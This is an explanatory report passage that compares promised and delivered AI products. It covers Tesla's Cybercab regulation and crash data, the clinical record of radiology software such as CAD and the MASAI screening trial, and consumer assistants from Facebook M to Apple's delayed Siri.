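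According to WardsAuto, Tesla could have asked for an exemption, but that would have limited it to 2,500 such vehicles a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that Musk's plan requires millions, so Tesla argues that the car already complies. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable interpretation under which it could comply. In International Business Times' *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi*, Koopman predicted that Tesla would offer a "creative interpretation" and keep operating while regulators resolved the dispute, which might take years.

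### The November crash reports

On 16 November NHTSA released crash data that included 43 reports about Tesla's robotaxis. Most of the crashes were minor. The median speed before a crash was 1 mph, the highest was 29 mph, and none happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) and UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026).

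The sceptical newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counts 24 crashes without a monitor and argues that they rose faster than mileage. Tesla's own mileage suggests that the crash rate fell. There were nine such crashes in about 380,000 miles up to late July, nine in the next 620,000 or so, and six in roughly a million miles in September. The rate therefore went from one per 42,000 miles to about one per 160,000, though late reports could still raise September's count. Motorhead's more damaging finding is that a remote operator was driving in five of the 43 crashes, and that in at least four of those the car had already stopped or could not proceed by itself.

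In its safety report, Tesla claims no injuries in 3.1 million driverless miles and estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. The federal data include a possible exception from September, when a Model Y in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. One injury crash would still be far below 9.1, if Tesla's estimate suits the slow streets its cars use. But 3.1 million miles is much too short a distance to judge the risk of death. By the 3/*N* formula, driving that far without a death is compatible with a death rate nearly 90 times the human rate.

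Four more Cybercab crashes appear in the separate file for driver aids, because these were test cars with steering wheels and human drivers. One hit another car at 53 mph on a Philadelphia highway, and the outcome is unknown. Two others caused minor injuries. Tesla has let NHTSA publish its descriptions of robotaxi crashes since May, but it withheld the descriptions of these four. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that descriptions of fatal crashes in customers' cars were also withheld.

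Without the descriptions, outsiders cannot tell who was at fault or whether the driver tried to intervene. They also cannot be sure that the software was driving at the moment of impact, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash if the driver aid was on at any time in the preceding 30 seconds. The withheld reports cover highway driving, about which the public robotaxi record has the least information because Tesla's robotaxis avoid highways.

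### Why late delivery did not stop the money

Unlike Argo, Tesla had income from selling cars and from customers who paid in advance for self-driving. It earned $12.6 billion in 2022, almost all of it from cars, after spending $3.1 billion on research and development of all kinds. The price of self-driving reached $15,000 per car that year.

Shareholders mattered less directly, since a company receives money when it sells new shares but not when investors trade existing ones. In 2020, the year the million robotaxis were due, Tesla raised about $12 billion by selling new shares. Its share price was so high that each of the two largest sales, of $5 billion, diluted existing shareholders by only about 1%.

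Investors valued Tesla's self-driving much like an option, which may pay a great deal later or nothing. If they believe a robotaxi business has a 20% chance of being worth $5 trillion in today's money, that chance adds $1 trillion to Tesla's value. If they require a 10% annual return, another year's delay lowers that amount by only 9%, but a fall in the chance of success from 20% to 10% halves it. A missed date therefore reduces Tesla's value only slightly, as long as shareholders don't think it makes success less likely.

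| Promise due | Share price when Musk made it | Share price at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017: coast-to-coast drive | $14 | $21 |
| End of 2020: a million robotaxis | $18 | $235 |
| End of 2021: more reliable than people | $288 | $352 |
| End of 2022: safer than a human | $312 | $123 |
| End of 2025: half the US population | $333 | $450 |

These prices are adjusted for later share splits. Only one of the five deadlines coincided with a fall in the share price, and other events explain much of that fall. In 2022 interest rates rose, technology shares generally fell, and Musk sold over $20 billion of his Tesla stock. The huge rise in 2020 had other causes too, including Tesla's first sustained profits. The table shows that missed deadlines did not by themselves drive shareholders away, but it does not show how much of the share price depended on self-driving.

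By early 2026 Tesla's share price depended considerably on the promise of self-driving. *Spannendes Jahr 2026 für Tesla-Aktie voraus* (2026) reported that the shares cost nearly 300 times expected earnings, and quoted Barclays analyst Dan Levy's view that car sales had become almost secondary. Sceptics think that price leaves no room for another decade of delay. JP Morgan still rated the shares "underweight" in June but had moved to neutral by late November.

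Tesla's supporters think it is late but still ahead of most carmakers. Dan Ives of the brokerage Wedbush forecast in December 2025 that Tesla, then worth about $1.5 trillion, would reach $2 trillion in 2026 and perhaps $3 trillion, with robotaxis in more than 30 US cities, according to finanzen.net's *Tesla-Aktie*. A year later, Tesla had robotaxis without monitors in eight cities, and its share price was lower than when he made the forecast.

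Tesla's shares did react to news about the Cybercab. Fortune (2026) reported that they rose on launch day and fell nearly 6% the next day, to $354.08, after NHTSA announced its audit. By 4 December they had recovered to about $423, but talk of a merger with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, makes it hard to attribute the recovery to the robotaxis.

Tesla is less able to withstand a failed promise now than it was in 2022. Its profit fell to $3.8 billion in 2025, and in the last quarter of that year it delivered about 77,000 fewer cars than a year earlier. It is also committing more factory capacity to the Cybercab, with plans to stop making its Cybertruck pickup in 2027 and to spend €3 billion on a German plant that could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029. If NHTSA rejects the certification, an exemption for 2,500 cars a year would cover less than a day of that plant's output at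 full capacity.

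## Radiology software and the radiologists it was meant to replace

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, are in much the same position as Tesla's customers. Software does part of the job, but a person remains responsible for all of it. American radiologists began working this way in 1998, with a product that spread to nearly every breast clinic but brought no measurable benefit. Much better software followed, but American hospitals still cannot hire enough radiologists, ten years after one of AI's most respected researchers advised people to stop training them.

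### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and a radiologist decides which of them need a closer look. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1998 after promising results on selected images. Few clinics bought it at first, but Congress then required Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, to pay extra for its use. The share of Medicare's film screening mammograms read with CAD rose from about 5% in 2001 to about 27% in 2003 (DOTmed, *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision*). By 2015 radiologists used it on more than 90% of all US mammograms (Los Angeles Times, *High-tech mammogram tool doesn’t boost cancer detection, study shows*, 2015).

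Researchers judge such a tool by its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the disease whom it identifies, and its *specificity*, the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published a study of CAD in ordinary clinics. They examined about 429,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, seven of which had started using the software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 healthy women, and biopsies rose by a fifth. Cancers found rose from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Seven clinics is a small sample, and their radiologists were new to the software. But Fenton's group got a similar result from 1.6 million mammograms at 90 clinics, according to *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study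 shows* (Yee, 2011).

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) dealt with the remaining objections in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. They compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, and adjusted for differences between the patients.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
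| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about the last row, which comes from a subgroup. Clinics had also chosen for themselves whether to use CAD, but a study of this size would probably have detected a large benefit.

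CAD probably failed partly because it made too many false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that it would, at best, reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist would have to find the one useful mark among them.

Radiologists also trusted CAD too much when it marked nothing. *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa's 2025 essay for the magazine Works in Progress, describes a 2004 experiment in which 20 breast specialists read mammograms with CAD and found barely half of the cancers. A second group read the same films without it and found 68%. The difference was largest where the software had missed the tumour, so the specialists seem to have assumed that an unmarked image showed no cancer. Uber's operator in Tempe had similarly relaxed because the car usually drove without trouble.

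### How a fee kept the software in use

In 2003 Medicare paid $19.13 for each mammogram a clinic read with computer-aided detection (CAD), according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003). A clinic with 10,000 Medicare patients a year could collect about $191,000 for running a program it had already bought. The fee was the same whether or not the software found anything.

Yee quotes an editorial on Fenton's larger study in which the biostatistician Donald Berry gave several other reasons for CAD's popularity. Manufacturers built it into digital mammography machines, radiologists found the marks comforting, and a doctor sued for malpractice might cite the absence of a mark as a defence. Insurers also found it hard to stop paying for CAD. In June 2007 the Oregon insurer ODS announced that it would do so because of Fenton's study, but it dropped the plan the following month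 (AuntMinnie, *CAD still not out of the woods, despite Oregon payor's reversal*).

By 2015 CAD was costing Americans more than $400 million a year. Fenton called for Medicare to stop covering it, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). Medicare stopped paying more for mammograms read with CAD in 2018, eleven years after his first study. Those paying for CAD could see that it did not do what the early tests had suggested, but the payment rules gave clinics a reason to keep using it.

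### Hinton's prediction

The software that followed CAD uses neural networks trained on labelled images. Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on these networks, spoke about radiology in 2016 at a conference that Data Skeptic identifies as Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. In the fullest transcript, on the teaching website MRI Questions, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off the cliff but has not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years because it would see far more images than they could, but he then conceded that "it might be ten years".

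The economist Joshua Gans was in the audience and remembers that nobody on stage objected. Gans separates Hinton's prediction that software would take over the reading of images from his advice to stop training radiologists. Hinton was an expert on the subject of the prediction, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors would order and who would be liable for mistakes.

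Hinton has since accepted much of this. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told the New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He went further in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), calling his forecast "a bad prediction". The two main reasons he gave were that cheaper reading had led doctors to order more scans, and that his idea of the job came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and only read images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones.

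On narrow tests, the software met even his shorter deadline. CheXNet, a model released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By early 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, three quarters of them in radiology, according to Assodigitale's *L’IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026).

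The profession grew anyway. US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and Mousa reports that vacancy rates were the highest ever. She puts average pay at $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about 36% over that decade, so the real increase was about 9%. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives a higher average of $571,000. The Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models in radiology, went from about 260 radiologists in 2016 to over 400, according to The Decoder. According to OODA Loop's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, the American College of Radiology expects the workforce to keep growing until 2055.

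*Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer imaging workers than expected for a region of its size. These workers are technologists, who operate the scanners, not the radiologists Hinton's prediction was about. The shortage does suggest strong demand for scans.

### More scans, and more to do than read them

Radiology had been through something similar in the early 2000s, when hospitals replaced film with digital images. Within a year, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27% more productive on plain X-rays and 98% more productive on CT scans. None lost their jobs. Results came back faster, so doctors ordered more scans, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

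Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's work. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it and the rest on supervising scans, teaching, and discussing results with other doctors and sometimes patients. If software halved the reading time, a radiologist's workload would fall by 18%, and a 22% increase in scans would fill the time again. Even if software did all the reading, each radiologist could handle only about 56% more scans, slightly less than the growth between 2000 and 2008.

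The 36% figure is more accurate for some radiologists than for others. One reader of Mousa's essay objected that many now work from home and do little besides read scans, much like Hinton's student. If reading takes 80% of someone's time, software that did all of it would let that person handle five times as many scans, and demand would probably not grow that much. Hinton's advice was therefore less sound for hospital radiologists than for those who read remotely.

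### Why test scores do not carry over

Radiology software often works less well in the clinic than in its tests. One reason is *shortcut learning*, in which a network picks up a clue that happens to appear with the disease in its training images but has nothing to do with the disease itself.

John Zech and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with chest X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of about 42,000 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in only about 1% of about 112,000 images from the National Institutes of Health. Hospitals use different machines, and their technicians place different metal markers at the edge of the image. A neural network could identify which of the two institutions an image came from more than 99.9% of the time.

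A program that used only that clue and flagged every Mount Sinai patient would catch about 92% of the pneumonia cases and wrongly flag only about 20% of the other patients. When Zech's team tested a pneumonia network on new images from the same two places, it ranked a patient with pneumonia above one without in 93% of pairs. On images from a third institution, in Indiana, the figure was 82%. Testing only on images from the original hospitals would not have revealed the problem.

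Many developers run only that kind of test. Of the models the FDA cleared in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested at a single hospital. Accuracy can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at other hospitals, according to Mousa. Developers also tend to leave out blurred or badly angled images and patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, which removes many of the cases that doctors find hard. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding because of the bright streaks they leave on the scan.

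Rare findings are a separate difficulty. A network needs many labelled examples, so companies build products for common diseases. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. Each product is usually built to answer one question, such as whether a chest CT shows a lung nodule. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, says in Wesleyan University's *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2026) that the tools mostly "look for one thing". A radiologist looks at the whole image and may notice a broken rib while checking for pneumonia. Self-driving companies also faced a long tail of rare cases, but they could shrink it by choosing where their cars drove, whereas a hospital has to treat whoever arrives.

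### When disease is rare, most alerts are false

Software can lose much of its value in the clinic even if its accuracy does not change. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a hospital uses it on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people with the disease | 90 | 10 |
| 9,900 people without it | 990 | 8,910 |

The tool produces 1,080 alerts, of which 990, or 92%, are false. A test set usually contains a much higher proportion of sick patients, because otherwise the developers would have to collect an enormous number of images. If half of the 10,000 patients were sick, 90% of the tool's alerts would be correct. An audience at the test and a radiologist in the clinic could therefore give opposite but accurate reports of the same program.

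To make half the alerts correct at 1% prevalence, the developers would have to raise specificity to about 99.1%, cutting false alarms by a factor of eleven. Using many narrow tools adds more false alarms. If a hospital ran 20 of them on each scan, each with 90% specificity and independent errors, 88% of healthy patients would get at least one false alert.

Only 10 of the 8,920 people without an alert (right column) have the disease, about one in 900. The tool is good at ruling out the disease but poor at confirming it, so a clinic may get more from it by using it to decide which scans need less attention.

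### The Swedish screening trial

Swedish researchers tested roughly this approach in MASAI, the best trial of radiology software so far. Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*. The software also marked suspicious areas, as CAD had.

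The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this method or to standard double reading, then followed them for two years. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection rates below are from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
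|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software found 29% more cancers without raising more false alarms and did 44% fewer readings, neither of which had happened with computer-aided detection (CAD).

*Interval cancers* are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. They matter because they are often aggressive and because they show what screening missed. The researchers set out to show that the new method did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The method therefore passed fairly narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

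The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case treating them was unnecessary. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the hopeful view, because most of the extra tumours were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Only longer follow-up can show whether that view is right.

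Many Swedish regions have started using the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. American clinics could not expect the same saving, because one radiologist usually reads each mammogram in the United States, and a 44% cut from two readings still leaves about 1.1 per woman. To go below one reading per woman, a clinic would have to let software clear some women without a radiologist, which MASAI did not test.

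Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for published research on 173 products with European approval as of March 2023. They found at least one peer-reviewed paper for 66% of the products, up from 36% of the 100 products in a 2020 review. But only 31% of the products had evidence of anything beyond technical performance and accuracy, such as an effect on doctors' decisions, patients' health or costs. Of the newer papers, 45% were independent of the company selling the product, and 16% followed patients forward in time instead of using old images. Hospitals therefore usually had little evidence about whether a product would help their own patients.

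### Time saved and lost

Radiologists are short of time, so they judge software partly by how much time it saves them. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, said in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that "detection and triage algorithms can slow radiology down", because someone has to check whether each detection is real. In the example above, dismissing the 990 false alerts at one minute each would take a radiologist sixteen and a half hours.

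Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist with training in AI, says in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that the software creates more work than it removes. On chest X-rays, for instance, it often mistakes a nipple for a possible tumour, which can lead to further tests. Siddiqui (2026) complains in *Addressing Radiology’s Workforce Crisis* that practices using many single-purpose products have to deal with pop-ups and separate logins.

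Software that takes over a tedious task does better. A Mayo Clinic radiologist helped develop a tool that measures kidney volume from images, and it saves her 15 to 30 minutes each time she uses it, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). She would otherwise measure the volume by hand, and the tool raises no alarms for her to check. Programs that draft reports are also popular. One saves about an hour in a nine-hour shift, according to Rad AI, the company that sells it.

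The results have been modest. About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way. In a 2025 survey that Mousa cites, only 19% of respondents who had begun piloting or deploying it in radiology reported a high degree of success.

### Where software may read without a doctor

Nearly all imaging software still assists a doctor, who reads the scan and signs the report. A company can sell such a tool in the United States by showing the FDA that the tool performs as well as a product already on the market. A tool that works alone must also recognise and reject images it cannot handle, because a fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

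IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, is one of the few AI products that work alone, though it is not radiology software. It checks photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. Its operating domain is very narrow. The patient must be an adult not already diagnosed with that damage, the clinic must supply two sharp photographs centred on the right spot, and the software must refer the patient to a specialist if the photographs are too poor.

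Europe has allowed slightly more. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit won approval for software that reports on chest X-rays by itself when it finds nothing abnormal and passes the rest to a radiologist. Ángel Morales of the Spanish radiology society told Xataka that EU law on AI requires effective supervision by a radiologist and forbids autonomous clinical decisions. That is a strict reading, since the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which need not mean a doctor reading every image. Those duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

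Approval would not be enough, because a hospital also needs insurance. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts. According to Mousa, many policies now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed, and one insurer, Berkley, sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". An insurer's worst case is much larger with software than with a doctor, because a single fault can affect every patient whose images the software reads, rather than one patient at a time. The maker of IDx-DR addressed this by promising to compensate clinics for the software's errors if they follow the label's instructions.

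Some hospital managers are impatient with the rules. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that he could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. One argument against doing so is that people and software miss different things. Langlotz imagines a program that finds 95% of lung nodules and a radiologist who finds 90%. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only 0.5% of nodules. In practice both will tend to miss the faintest ones, so the benefit is smaller, and the 2004 experiment suggests that it disappears if the radiologist just trusts the program.

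More general systems may eventually make narrow tools obsolete. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, an AI system that works through a case by asking questions and ordering tests, which involves much more of a doctor's reasoning than spotting a nodule does. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), it reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

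But the cases were simulations. The researchers knew the answers in advance, no real patient gave a vague or mistaken reply, and a wrong test had no real consequences. MYCIN also did well against doctors in the 1970s but never entered routine care. A fair trial of MAI-DxO would have to follow real patients, as MASAI did, and count unnecessary tests as well as correct diagnoses.

### Who pays for imaging software

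Most of the companies that followed CAD had no fee like Medicare's. Isidro and Jha (2020) wrote that neither Medicare nor private insurers paid for radiology AI. Later that year Medicare agreed to temporarily pay up to $1,040 per patient for stroke software from Viz.ai, but this was an exception. A hospital usually has to recover the cost of a product from the time it saves.

That limits what vendors can charge. At $520,000 a year for 2,080 hours, a radiologist's time costs about $4 a minute. Software that saves one minute per scan is worth at most about $4 per scan, much less than Medicare paid for CAD in 2003, and software that makes the radiologist slower is worth nothing unless it improves care. Mayo's kidney tool would be worth $60 to $125 per use at the same rate, but few scans need that measurement. A company that sells narrow tools at these prices needs either a very large number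 of scans or many products, each with its own approval.

Isidro and Jha reported that start-ups had raised more than $500 million by 2020. They thought there were already too many start-ups and that the market was "at risk of extinction or irrelevance". Antonissen and colleagues counted 33 new products launched in Europe in 2019, 44 in 2020, 24 in 2021 and 4 in 2022. They attribute the fall to a crowded market that had reduced investors' interest, and to stricter EU rules for medical devices. The rules took effect in May 2021, so some companies may have hurried to launch in 2020, which would exaggerate the drop.

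Several investments ended badly. IBM bought the imaging company Merge Healthcare for about $1 billion in 2015, hoping to teach its Watson system to read scans, and sold it along with much of its health business in 2022. Other companies merged, as when Nanox, which makes X-ray machines, agreed in 2021 to buy the Israeli start-up Zebra Medical Vision for up to $200 million in shares. Some companies still raised money. Aidoc, which sells software that flags urgent scans, raised $110 million in 2022 and another $150 million in 2025.

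R2 Technology, which developed the CAD program in Fenton's first study, may have given its investors one of the better returns despite having the weakest product. Hologic, a maker of mammography machines, bought the company for about $220 million in 2006. Medicare's fee was then in effect, and the first large study to question the software came out the following year.

Imaging AI was too small to test Marcus's fear of a general downturn. The $500 million that start-ups had raised over several years was about a third of 1% of worldwide private investment in AI in 2021 alone. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, losing all of it would hardly have changed the total. Imaging AI also differed from the chatbots and programming tools that attracted investors after 2022, which customers could buy without approval from a radiologist, a regulator or a malpractice insurer.

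## Consumer assistants that were shown and then withdrawn or delayed

Buyers can discover a digital assistant's faults within days of its launch because they use it for everyday requests, such as booking a table or finding an old message. Between 2015 and 2024, Facebook, Google, Apple and two start-ups presented assistants that seemed able to handle a wide range of requests. Each company delivered much less than it had shown, or delivered it years late.

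### Facebook M

In August 2015, Facebook launched M, the assistant whose cutback Marcus cited in 2018, inside its Messenger chat app. According to Social Media Today, M could book tickets, negotiate a lower utility bill or draw a picture on request, and contractors oversaw everything it did. Facebook called the contractors trainers and did not hide that they existed. But The Christian Science Monitor's *Meet M, Facebook’s new personal assistant* reported that they were supposed to behave like a computer. Users therefore could not tell how much of the work the software had done.

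Facebook expected the software to take over gradually by learning from records of trainers correcting its replies and completing tasks. Until then, people would fill the gaps in its understanding of language and check that purchases were reasonable and legal (Smith, 2015, *Facebook's digital assistant blends AI with customer service staff*). Fortune (2015) took Facebook's willingness to pay so many people as a sign that it expected a large payoff.

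The hand-over from trainers to software never happened. A source told WIRED that M had never automated more than 30% of requests. This was partly because the requests were too varied to give the software many examples of each kind. Some also required a phone call or a judgement about taste, which the software of the time could not manage. Because the trainers handled requests well, users asked for harder things, and the software fell further behind. Alexandre Lebrun, who worked on M, told MIT Technology Review in 2017 that people began by asking about the weather, then wanted a restaurant, and after a while asked M to organise their wedding.

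Messenger had 700 million users. If each had made one request a month, and each request had taken a trainer three minutes (both figures are hypothetical), Facebook would have needed about 219,000 full-time trainers. Automating 30% of the work would have cut that to 153,000, and even automating 95% would have left 11,000. Facebook instead limited M to about 2,000 testers, according to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), though WIRED put the number at 10,000. Facebook closed the service on 19 January 2018. Business Insider's *Facebook is killing off M* reported that only M's automatic suggestions, which offered small actions during a chat, survived. Facebook did not publish the experiment's cost.

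### Google Duplex

In May 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played an audience a recording of software phoning a hair salon. The voice said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the woman who answered seemed not to realise she was talking to a machine. Axios later pointed out that she had not given the salon's name and that the recording had no background noise. Google would not identify the business or say whether it had edited the call.

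Google claimed less for the system, Duplex, in its technical description than in its stage demonstration. Duplex could hold a natural conversation only about tasks that engineers had thoroughly trained it to do, such as booking a table, making a hair appointment or asking about holiday opening hours. When it detected that it could not complete a call, it handed the call to a human operator.

Google released Duplex that November to some Pixel owners in a few American cities, for restaurant bookings only. In May 2019 the company told the New York Times that a person had placed about 25% of the calls and had stepped in during about 15% of the rest, so people were involved in about 36% of calls. In the newspaper's own trial, people made three of the four successful bookings, though that is a very small sample.

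Duplex did best when the conversation could go in only a few directions. A restaurant booking needs little more than a date, a time, a name and the number of guests, and a question about opening hours needs even less. In 2020 Google used Duplex to make about three million updates to business listings. In 2022 it closed a separate version that filled in web forms, such as those for cinema bookings. By July 2025, seven years after the salon recording, Google was offering American users of its search engine automated calls to ask local businesses about prices and availability.

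### Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit R1

Two start-ups tried to sell a general assistant as a gadget. Humane, founded by former Apple employees, made a screenless pin that people wore on their clothes and spoke to. A laser projected its display onto the wearer's palm. Rabbit's R1 was a small orange box with a screen. Jesse Lyu, Rabbit's founder, said its "large action model" had learned to operate apps as a person would.

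| | AI Pin | Rabbit R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch event | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Price | $699, plus $24 a month | $199 |
| Units sold | About 10,000 | Over 100,000 |
| Use some months later | About 7,000 not returned by August 2024 | About 5,000 daily users in September 2024 |

Humane's AI Pin gave a wrong answer in its own launch video. Asked where to see the next total solar eclipse, it recommended Australia and East Timor, but the eclipse would cross North America. Reviewers who received pins in April 2024 complained of wrong answers, waits of several seconds and overheating. According to the New York Times, Humane's executives had often chilled the pins with ice packs before showing them to investors and possible partners, so that they would run for longer. Customers got two spare batteries to swap during the day. In June, Humane told customers to stop using the charging case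 because its battery might catch fire.

Humane had hoped to sell 100,000 pins in a year. The Verge obtained sales records showing about $9 million of revenue, and more returns than purchases between May and August. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets, including its software and patents, for $116 million, about half of the $230 million investors had put in. Ten days later Humane switched off its servers, and the pins lost nearly all their functions. Only people who had bought one in the previous 90 days or so could get a refund.

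The R1 reached customers with connections to only four services, for music, taxis, food delivery and image generation, and reviewers found them unreliable. Its battery could run down within a day while idle, until Rabbit improved this with a software update. Lyu later told Fast Company that Rabbit had released the R1 early to get ahead of larger companies. By his figures, about one buyer in twenty used it on a given day. Rabbit was better than Humane at turning a demonstration into sales, perhaps because its price was low enough for people to take a chance, but it was no better at keeping users.

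### Apple's personalised Siri

On 10 June 2024 Apple showed a new version of its assistant, Siri, that could search a user's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and take actions inside apps. In the demonstration, an Apple manager asked when her mother's flight would land, where they were having lunch and how long the drive would take. Siri answered by combining information from an email, a text message and live data.

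Apple advertised these abilities when it launched the iPhone 16 that September, but the phone went on sale without them. It withdrew the advertisements only after announcing a delay in March 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple to Pay $250 Million to Settle Class Action* (2026). "It's going to take us longer than we thought," Apple said in the statement, which TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri* prints in full.

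A week later Bloomberg reported that a Siri director, Robby Walker, had given the reason at an internal meeting. The features worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time, according to the passage quoted in Willison (2025). If errors were independent, a demonstration of three questions would succeed without an error between 30% and 51% of the time. Apple records its presentations in advance, so it could have repeated a failed take, but customers would have encountered the failures when they needed the features, for example on the way to the airport.

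Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, has said the demonstration used real working software. He said in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview* that Apple had been developing two designs. The first was working by the 2024 conference, and Apple expected to release it by December, or by spring at the latest. Engineers spent months extending it to more actions and improving its search, but it never became reliable enough, so Apple moved to the second design. Federighi had an interest in denying that the demonstration was fake, but his account fits Walker's figures. Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, later said Apple had torn it down and rebuilt it, as Christoffel (2026) reports in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*.

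Customers and shareholders both sued Apple. The first customer filed in March 2025, and seven related cases followed, according to Law360's *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*. The customers argued that Apple's advertising had misled them into paying more for their phones. In May 2026 Apple agreed to pay $250 million, less than its average daily profit in 2025. Lawyers expected each claimant to receive at least $61 per phone, according to MacRumors' *Siri AI Settlement* (2026). Apple asked the judge in February 2026 to dismiss the shareholders' case, arguing that nothing proved it had known in June 2024 that the features would be late (Channel Africa, *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction*).

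Apple released the rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, on 14 September 2026 as part of its iOS 27 phone software. The assistant still had a beta label.

| Ability shown in June 2024 | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Finding information in the user's messages, emails and photos | Released in September, and extended to more personal data in October |
| Answering questions about what is on the screen | Released in September |
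| Taking actions inside apps | Some released in September, such as drafting an email; many more still in testing |

The missing actions cover 14 of Apple's own apps and include creating calendar events with invitees and organising files by voice. Apple had promised them as part of the upgrade but left them out of the September release, according to International Business Times' *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta 2 With Smarter Siri AI*. Gizchina's *iOS 27.3 Is Almost Here, and iPhone Duo Owners Win Big* (2026) gives mid-December as their expected release date.

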